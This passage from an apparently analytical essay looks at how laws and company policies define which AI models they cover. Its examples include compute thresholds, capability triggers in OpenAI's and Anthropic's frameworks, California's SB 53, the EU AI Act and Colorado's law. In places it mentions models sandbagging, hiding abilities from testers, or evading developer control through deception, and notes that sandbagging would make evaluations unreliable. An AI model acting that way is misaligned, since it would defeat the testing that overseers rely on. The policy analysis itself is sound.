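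It is unclear how many capable models are already below the threshold, and the laws do little to clarify this. Sexton named seven models as frontier in May 2026, including DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral Large 3, but the list is a judgement about ability and gives no compute figures. The report that New York requires for each new frontier model has to include a website, a contact, a release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It doesn't have to include the training compute, which decides whether the law applies. A developer whose model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't have to report anything. As with New York City's hiring tools, outsiders can't tell a developer that is below the threshold from one that has miscounted. New York's financial regulator, which will enforce the Act, has broad power to make rules and might be able to ask for the figure. Requiring every developer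 above, say, 10²⁵ operations to report its training compute would be a very small burden, and it would show how many of them were stopping just short of the threshold.

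## Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

Drafters who doubt that compute is a good proxy for dangerous capabilities can make the capabilities themselves a criterion. In principle, the rule then covers only models that can do great harm, whatever their size. In practice, most such rules also require a model to meet other criteria, so a dangerous model that fails one of them may not be covered.

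### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a definition of this kind alongside its compute thresholds. It required companies to report to the government on their "dual-use foundation models". In the wording that the Institute for Law & AI quotes, a model had to meet all of these criteria:

- its training data are broad
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting hidden parts of the data
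- it has at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Any one of these is enough to meet this criterion, and the words "such as" before the list leave room for other dangers. The definition therefore covered a wide range of dangers, though only a narrow set of models.

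A hypothetical biology model called Heron has 7 billion parameters, was trained only on genetic sequences, and could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

| Required element | Heron | Heron with 40 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad training data | no | no |
| Self-supervision | yes | yes |
| Tens of billions of parameters | no | yes |
| Wide range of contexts | no | no |
| Serious danger | yes | yes |

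Heron fails three of the five elements. It would have been excluded even without the parameter count, because it also fails the two elements about generality. Like New York's "foundation model" criteria, those elements exclude weather models, but they also exclude specialised models that could be dangerous, such as those that specialise in viruses.

The order partly filled this gap by falling back on compute, with a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biology models. If Heron was trained on 3 trillion genetic "letters", the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.26 × 10²³ operations, just above the threshold. With 5 billion parameters, it would have been just below, at 9 × 10²².

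The wording of the lower threshold, which applied to "any model", favours reading it as a separate test from the five-part definition. If a biology model above 10²³ also had to meet that definition, the threshold would have covered almost nothing, since a model trained mainly on biological sequences can hardly have broad training data. The majority in *Pulsifer* relied on a similar argument about redundancy.

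#### "Could be easily modified to exhibit"

These words widen the fifth element considerably. A developer might train a general model to refuse questions about weapons, or remove some of its knowledge of hacking before release. The model would still meet the fifth element if someone could restore the ability with a little further training. Under the order, a model also met the definition even if its developer gave users a version with technical safeguards. The UN text on autonomous weapons has no such wording, so it is unclear whether it covers a drone that ships with its attack mode switched off.

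The order didn't specify how easy the modification had to be. A chatbot would plainly qualify if $500 of further training could give it expert hacking skills, and it probably wouldn't if that took $5 million and a team of specialists, but a developer and a regulator could argue about most cases in between. Cheaper training methods would make more models "easy" to modify, so the category could grow without any change to the text or the models.

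The phrase did not apply to the other four elements. A company could easily connect Heron to a general chatbot, but the order did not cover a model just because someone could easily make it more general.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities that will determine which models qualify as a "covered frontier model". The order itself doesn't define the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A secret test is hard to design around because developers don't know which scores to avoid. But the secrecy also means that nobody can tell from the text whether the order covers a model, though Sun and colleagues wanted definitions to make that possible. A test of cyber abilities would also miss Heron. The review that follows is voluntary, and the Congressional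 Research Service warns of gaps if developers decline to take part or agencies draw the criteria narrowly.

### OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger

Developers have also written capability triggers for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for severe harm from its models. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and assesses whether a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level of capability in each. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

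According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a danger should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must meet all five conditions, though either alternative satisfies the fifth. The examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from OpenAI.

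| Condition | A danger that it tends to leave out |
| --- | --- |
| Plausible | one with no known route to serious harm |
| Measurable | a model that hides its abilities from testers |
| Severe | a large number of small frauds |
| Net new | a harm that people can already cause as easily without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | a slow harm that society could still correct, such as growing dependence on chatbots |

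"Measurable" is the condition most open to objection, because a danger is just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts several dangers that it understands less well or can't yet evaluate properly into "research categories". AINews lists these as long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological risks, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. A nuclear attack would be severe and irremediable, so nuclear risks can't be off the main list for failing those two conditions.

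If a model can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, its results on the tracked dangers also become unreliable. A framework that does not track this ability because it is hard to measure could therefore fail to detect a dangerous model in an area it does track.

The condition has a reasonable defence. A threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything, and a company with limited staff has to choose where to build tests first. The five conditions work well enough for setting priorities but less well as a list of what could go wrong, and people outside the company may read the tracked areas as such a list.

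OpenAI's original 2023 list included persuasion, but the company dropped it in the 2025 rewrite, whose conjunctive test excluded it. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. That document covers the subject again, with headings for "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control".

### When Anthropic's policy requires a delay

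According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its commitments to delay also depend on competitors.

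Anthropic commits to delay if necessary in two scenarios. Both involve a "highly capable" model, a term the policy ties to the automation of AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, *and* there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
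- There is strong evidence that *all* competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of that kind. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

All the conditions in a scenario must be met, but only one scenario needs to apply. In the table, Anthropic is assumed to have a highly capable model and inadequate protections.

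| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Committed to delay? |
| --- | --- |
| None will soon have such a model | yes |
| Some have one, and all of those have strong protections | yes, until it matches them |
| Some have one, and at least one of those has weak protections | no |
| The evidence is unclear | no |

The third row is probably the most dangerous, since it describes a close race in which somebody is careless. In a third scenario, a competitor introduces a better safety measure, and Anthropic promises only a significant effort to match it, not necessarily a delay.

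Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. This is a serious argument for a single company, but it gets weaker if every company adopts the policy. If three equally advanced laboratories had this policy and no strong safety arguments, none would be committed to delay, because none would have a lead or competitors with strong protections.

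Critics called the rewrite a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Both points can be true, since people had relied on the policy even though Anthropic's power to amend it made it a weaker commitment than it looked.

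#### The threshold for automated AI research

The term "highly capable" has an "or" in it too. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which has two routes. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this has several conditions of its own:

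- Anthropic observes *or* expects progress at twice the baseline rate
- it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling
- if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely

The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is higher. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing over a year, so twice that rate means an 81-fold increase (9²). If AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at the old rate and the threshold isn't met, even though AI is responsible for half of the progress. A revision in July 2026 made this explicit. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace may just continue.

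The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below the threshold factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's unpublished version. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

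On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction. But the delay scenarios depend on whether a *model* is highly capable, not on how fast a company's research is advancing, so it is unclear which model, if any, now counts as highly capable.

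Three weeks later, Anthropic pushed back the training of its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, and postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company might extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in any circumstances. The episode is some evidence that a company can be careful even when its policy has a narrow trigger, but a voluntary pause creates no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to next time.

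In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects this looseness in both directions. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he thinks the laboratory will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the laboratory to treat the model as though it had crossed. Legislators can't count on companies to do the latter, because a company that wants to avoid a statutory duty has good reason to insist on the exact wording.

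### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, but it uses dangerous abilities to decide what the largest of them must look for. They have to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that meets all of the following conditions:

- **Cause:** the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, materially contributes to the harm.
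- **Scale:** more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, *or* property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- **Single incident:** the harm comes from one event.
- **Listed conduct:** the model does any one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

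The table applies these conditions to five invented events, in each of which a frontier model contributes materially to the harm.

| Event | Scale | Single incident | Listed conduct | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An agent acting alone steals $1.5 billion from a bank | yes | yes | yes | yes |
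| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of equipment | yes | yes | no | no |
| A chatbot's medical advice contributes to 200 deaths over two years | yes | no | no | no |
| An agent acting alone steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year | yes | doubtful | yes | doubtful |

The third event is the most surprising because human oversight, normally a safeguard, takes the attack off the list. The cyberattack item applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model, while the weapons item has no such condition. A developer could therefore find that its model can't hack alone and have no duty under this definition to examine how much it helps a skilled criminal, though most developers examine this anyway.

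The single-incident condition is easier to defend. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to more than 50 serious injuries over a year, so without this condition the category would include ordinary accidents. The condition works badly when an agent commits the same crime many times. A court would have to decide whether 200,000 thefts by one agent are one incident or 200,000, and whether the losses meet the $1 billion threshold may depend on that decision.

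The definition also has exclusions, including one for information a model outputs that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

A company can end up using the same term in two senses. Anthropic states in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and that it addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. The chemical attack that kills 60 people meets SB 53's definition but probably not the policy's, while a slow breakdown of the financial system might meet the policy's definition but fail SB 53's single-incident test.

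### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act prohibits some systems outright, and since February 2025 these have included certain manipulative ones. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission divided this prohibition into four conditions and treated them as cumulative:

- someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative *or* deceptive techniques
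- these have the aim *or* the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have
- the behaviour causes significant harm *or* is reasonably likely to

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

Each "or" inside a condition removes a defence. A provider can't avoid the rule by showing that its deceptive technique wasn't subliminal, or that it meant well, if the effect was to distort people's behaviour. But the conditions are joined by "and", so the rule doesn't apply if any one of them isn't met. For example, a companion app might make users feel guilty for leaving and so persuade them to keep paying $10 a month. It probably uses a manipulative technique and changes what people decide, but its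 provider would argue that $10 a month isn't significant harm. If the app instead persuaded lonely users to stop taking their medication, all four conditions could be met.

The third condition is also hard to prove for any one person, because it depends on what that person would otherwise have done. If a provider's experiment shows that 3% of users subscribe after a neutral message and 5% after a manipulative one, about two in five of the subscriptions in the second group would not have happened otherwise, but nobody can tell which. The Act partly deals with this by referring to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", so a regulator could rely on the result for the group. However, the regulator would need access to such an experiment, and the provider may never have run one.

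There is a good reason for such strict conditions. Ordinary advertising tries to change people's decisions, often while giving them little information, so a ban that required only a manipulative technique could cover much lawful persuasion. A ban is also a far heavier consequence than a duty to write a report. Narrow conditions make more sense for a ban than for OpenAI's list of dangers to watch, because watching a danger that turns out to be minor takes only some staff time.

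### How test results depend on the set-up

A capability trigger is meant to apply before harm happens, and it works only if testing brings out the ability. Results vary a great deal with the set-up, meaning the tools, instructions, time and number of attempts that testers give a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% score.

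ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but if the same gap appeared on a hacking test and the trigger were a score of 80%, the rule would cover the model with one set-up but not the other. A standard set-up is better for comparing models because each gets the same help. For a safety trigger, the higher score is usually more relevant because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best.

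The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. That is alarming for a task such as breaking into a network, where software can try again within seconds and success is obvious, but less so where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. Developers have sometimes tested models without even basic techniques, such as letting them reason in steps or keeping the best of several answers. Failure in such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

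#### Every test or any one

A rule with several tests has to specify how many a model must pass to trigger it. This involves the same trade-off as serial versus parallel testing, and the trade-off becomes extreme as tests are added. Suppose there are 30 independent tests, and a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each one, while a harmless model has a 2% chance of passing each by accident. Requiring all 30 passes would catch only about 4% of dangerous models, while requiring any one pass would catch practically all of them, along with about 45% of harmless models.

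Whether a rule should require success on all the tests or on only one depends on what the tests represent. If they cover different steps of one attack, it makes sense to require success on all of them, since an attacker who can't complete one step fails. If they are different set-ups for the same step, one success should be enough, because it shows that the model can complete that step. The next table gives a hypothetical model's success rates on the three steps of a network attack, with a trigger of 75% for each step.

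| Step | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a flaw | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Exploit it | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| Spread through the network | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The model fails one step in each of the two set-ups, but an attacker can get it to pass every step by switching between them. A rule that required a model to pass all the steps within a single set-up would not cover this model. The trigger should instead use the model's best result for each step across both set-ups, and apply if all of those results are high enough.

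Even this may set the bar too high, because a person can do the step that the model can't. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore asks what a well-resourced team could do with the model's help that would require a world-leading specialist if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were instead compared only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to more than the threshold without any one of them appearing to pass it. However, measuring what a team can do requires trials with people, which are slower than running a model through a set of questions.

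#### Failing to rule an ability out

Some triggers now apply when a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, rather than only when there is proof of one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the preceding days. These unclear results put Astra above the threshold, whereas a rule that required proof would have left it below.

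The change also reverses the usual effect of adding tests with "and". If a developer must rule the ability out on every test, each new test makes the trigger more likely to apply, because one unclear result is enough to set it off. A developer gains nothing by testing poorly under such a rule, since poor tests rule out very little.

The drawback is that the trigger may apply to many harmless models as tests become less able to show that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for all its later frontier models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so it did not have to settle a close call before preparing a report.

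Capability tests also come later than compute estimates, which a developer can make before training starts. A developer can test a model only after at least part of the training is done, when someone could already steal it or use it inside the company. Anthropic's research threshold avoids some of this delay by counting what the company expects as well as what it observes, but this gives outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

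## What is lost when a definition is made broad

A trigger that applies whenever a developer can't rule out a danger will cover many harmless models, and so will most definitions that join their criteria with "or". A broad definition can cause trouble before it imposes any duties, as happened in New York City. Defenders of broad definitions often say that covering a harmless system does little damage if the duties are light, but light duties don't prevent this earlier trouble.

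### Not knowing who is covered

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force to recommend how the city should manage the automated systems its agencies use. The law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions", and gave machine learning as only one example. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) explained in its final report that a literal reading might cover an employee's use of a spreadsheet formula to add up figures. The law's narrower term for agencies' systems required the decisions to concern rules, policies or actions that affect the public, but a spreadsheet that totals a family's income for a benefit claim would also meet that requirement.

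The members disagreed about whether this was a problem. Some wanted to keep the definition broad, because a narrower one might leave out tools that deserved a closer look. Others feared that a broad definition would divert the city from the systems the council had in mind and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. They discussed alternatives for months without agreeing on one, then proposed that agencies rank their tools by features such as complexity, use of personal information and possible effects on people's liberty or finances, and start with the highest-ranked. They left the details of the ranking to a future city office. In 18 months the task force reviewed four actual systems. Some members had seen difficulties in reviewing any, partly because tools that met such a broad definition were hard to identify.

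The definition probably deserves less blame for the task force's failure than O'Shaughnessy (2022) gives it in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The members also disagreed about whether the new office should have enforcement powers, how specific their recommendations should be and what information agencies could lawfully share. Excluding spreadsheets would have settled only the dispute over the definition.

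#### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act addresses the spreadsheet problem by adding a requirement. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must be machine-based, have some autonomy and infer from its input "how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. It "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Almost any program runs on a machine and produces outputs that influence something, so coverage depends mostly on the word "infers".

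The EU AI Act's recital 12, which explains the definition of an AI system, makes the word "infers" harder to apply. It excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. An expert system that diagnoses diseases using rules written by doctors seems to fit both descriptions.

The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, they describe four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition because they infer only "in a narrow manner":

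- systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods such as linear and logistic regression
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or using an ordinary spreadsheet
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that follows set rules and doesn't learn from data
- simple prediction, such as a financial forecast from a basic statistical rule

This settles the spreadsheet case, but the logic behind the list is unclear, according to the blog. The guidelines treat early medical expert systems as AI, although people wrote their rules, and exclude the chess program because it relies on rules instead of learning. They don't distinguish "basic" prediction from more advanced prediction. They also aren't binding, so a court or a national authority could disagree with them.

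The item on regression could matter most. Regression fits a formula to past data, and banks and insurers commonly use it to score applicants. If it falls outside the definition, a bank that scores borrowers this way has no high-risk duties, while a competitor that uses a neural network has them, even if both reject the same people. The competitor could avoid the duties by going back to regression.

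Simple methods can also do serious harm. In 2020, UK regulators used an algorithm to set school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. O'Shaughnessy notes that it relied on decades-old statistical methods but had the same bias problems as complex systems, and that senior officials resigned over it. A definition limited to modern techniques could leave out similar systems.

Clear guidance can reduce uncertainty without changing a definition. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) turned the AI Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, but explanations and practical examples helped them considerably.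 The tool also gave contact details for experts, but a firm of five people may not have experts to contact.

### What compliance costs, and for how many

Most estimates of the AI Act's costs go back to a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues for the European Commission. That study estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by appliedAI Institute for Europe.

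The €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cited appears to come from a 2021 paper by Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller took the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, and added about €71,000 for a year's upkeep. This assumes the company has no such system already. The estimate that compliance adds 17% to development costs is based on about €29,000 of compliance work for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied to Mueller that the 17% applies only to companies that had done none of what the Act requires. Both figures are probably far too high for a maker of medical devices, which already needs a quality management system, but they could be too low for a start-up that has to hire consultants.

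These costs fall only on high-risk systems, so the total depends on how many there are. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, tested this estimate against draft texts of the Act in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). Its sister institute later examined the same question using the final text.

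| Study | What it classified | High-risk | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 106 AI systems for general business functions | 18% | 40% |
| 2026 | 628 German AI start-ups | 25.4% of the 559 it could classify | 69 start-ups (11%) |

The share of high-risk systems in the 2023 sample could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. One open question was whether software with a safety-critical function counts as a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails. In discussions with appliedAI, the European institutions leaned towards putting most of the unclear cases in the lower-risk class.

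The 2026 result is much higher than the Commission's estimate at least partly because it measures the share of companies rather than the share of uses. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest product, and the start-ups had about four uses of AI each. If 7% of uses were high-risk, independently of one another, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). A company's products tend to resemble one another, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the share.

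A high-risk class can be large without being over-inclusive. In the 2023 study, nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 for marketing and sales. The Act was meant to cover software that helps decide who gets a job. Unnecessary regulation is more likely among borderline systems. For example, a program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could become high-risk if it used the employees' characteristics.

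Companies also have to pay to find out which class their systems are in, even when those systems are harmless. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists on its team could identify some cases as high-risk, and concluded that classification needs people from several disciplines. A small firm may need both a lawyer and an engineer to confirm that it has no duties.

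There is less evidence that classification puts off investors. Suppliers told appliedAI in 2023 that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. But in the 2026 study, high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.2 million, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very large investments pull up both averages. The duties also hadn't started, so investors may not have taken them into account yet.

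### Spreading a regulator's attention

The earlier example of 1,000 models can illustrate the fear that broad coverage would divert attention from the important systems. In that example, 20 models were dangerous, about 24 met both criteria, and about 206 met at least one. Suppose the regulator has enough staff to examine 50 models a year.

| Law and method of choosing | Dangerous models examined |
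| --- | --- |
| "And": examine all 24 covered models | 14.4 |
| "Or": examine 50 of the 206 at random | 4.8 |
| "Or": start with models that meet both criteria, then pick at random | 15.1 |

With random inspections, the broader law leads the regulator to examine a third as many dangerous models as the narrow one would. If the regulator starts with the models most likely to be dangerous, the broader law does slightly better than the narrow one. So a broad definition wastes attention mainly when the regulator can't rank the covered systems or isn't allowed to. The New York task force's proposal followed the same reasoning, but ranking requires the regulator to know something about each system, and the task force couldn't settle how to rank them. An agency that works mostly from complaints, as New York City's did with its hiring law, lets other people decide which systems it examines first.

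### Vagueness in court

US courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it requires. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law, which gave developers and users of "high-risk" systems duties to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care". It also argued that the law compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado and violated equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case only on the equal protection claim.

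Vagueness is a different fault from breadth. A law on "all software" would be broad but would clearly cover spreadsheets. A law on "unreasonably risky chess programs" would be both narrow and vague. "Reasonable care", one of the terms xAI objected to, defines what companies must do, not which systems the law covers. xAI's argument about conduct outside Colorado was closer to a complaint about breadth, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. The vagueness argument remains untested because the state agreed to hold off enforcing the law and then replaced it.

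Even a law with a narrow subject can face a claim that it is too broad. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban as overbroad, which in US free speech law means that it forbids too much lawful expression along with the unlawful kind. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a federal court refused to suspend the ban in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore gives drafters little guidance on how broad such a ban can be. xAI has appealed.

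### Attacks on SB 1047 from both sides

A broad definition can also lose a proposal support, as when Israel objected that early UN wording on autonomous weapons would cover ordinary homing missiles. But narrowing a definition doesn't always win that support back. California's SB 1047 still failed after amendments in 2024 narrowed its definition by replacing "or" with "and" and adding cost floors.

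Many developers opposed the bill. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced it, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California, and asked for federal rules instead. Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had a further objection. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and so discourage them from sharing their work. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful applications instead of the general technology.

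Little of this concerned the number of models covered. Someone who publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies, so a duty to prevent misuse is hard to meet however many models the law covers. Raising the cost threshold would have reassured university laboratories and start-ups, but not a company such as Meta, which was spending enough to exceed any likely threshold and publishing the weights of the models it trained.

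Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the definition for covering both too little and too much. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covers, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, regardless of whether anyone uses the system in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports both complaints, though its headline mentions only the second.

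Both complaints can be right, because a proxy can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones at the same time. Heron, the invented biology model from the previous section, is small and dangerous, so the bill would have missed it. The bill would also have covered a giant model, likewise invented, that a shop uses only to sort email. Adding a criterion with "or" could bring in Heron but could not exclude the email sorter, while adding one with "and" could do the reverse. To answer both complaints, a drafter would have to add criteria in both ways, for example by covering models that are large *and* used for critical decisions, *or* that have a dangerous ability.

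Newsom would like this drafting more than the bill's supporters would. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a state can either require developers to build such systems safely or let them build unsafe ones and restrict how people use them, and that nobody can enforce those restrictions. The shop's email sorter might have the same weights as a model that criminals use to write malware. If so, a state that exempts the model because the shop uses it to sort email also gives up the chance to make the developer test it.

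A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which covers some models that the final SB 1047 would have left out but imposes lighter duties. He seems to have objected less to breadth alone than to breadth combined with heavy duties, although a report by experts he had asked for advice also came out between the two bills and may have influenced him.

### The EU's delay and Colorado's new law

In 2026 the EU and Colorado both retreated from AI laws that critics had called too sweeping, but neither case is strong evidence that broad definitions don't last.

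The EU's duties for high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that the amendment left the rules for classifying systems essentially unchanged. If breadth had been the main problem, lawmakers would probably have removed some uses from the list.

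Late preparation is a better explanation for the delay. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on technical standards and guidelines, and member states that were late setting up enforcement authorities. Consultation on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* ran until 23 July 2026, ten days before the duties were originally due to begin. Breadth may have contributed, since a class that includes both hiring software and medical devices needs more standards than a class with one kind of product. But companies under a narrower law would still need the standards to be finished before they could follow them.

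Colorado replaced its law on 14 May 2026, before the old one had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new scope as significantly narrower. A system is covered only if it processes personal data and its output is both more than a trivial factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, health care or similar opportunity and affects the outcome. The law expressly excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning. The New York task force had spent meetings on whether such tools were covered.

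Other parts of the change made coverage wider. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law drops exemptions for some federally regulated companies and so covers many that the old law left out. The new law also protects job applicants and some people who live outside the state. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) concludes that the law "retains broad applicability". The duties changed more clearly than the scope. Companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments or take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They must tell people when they use such a system, explain bad outcomes within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

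Several pressures led to the new law:

- **Burden:** Governor Polis signed the 2024 law while warning of its "complex compliance regime". Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that five other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns.
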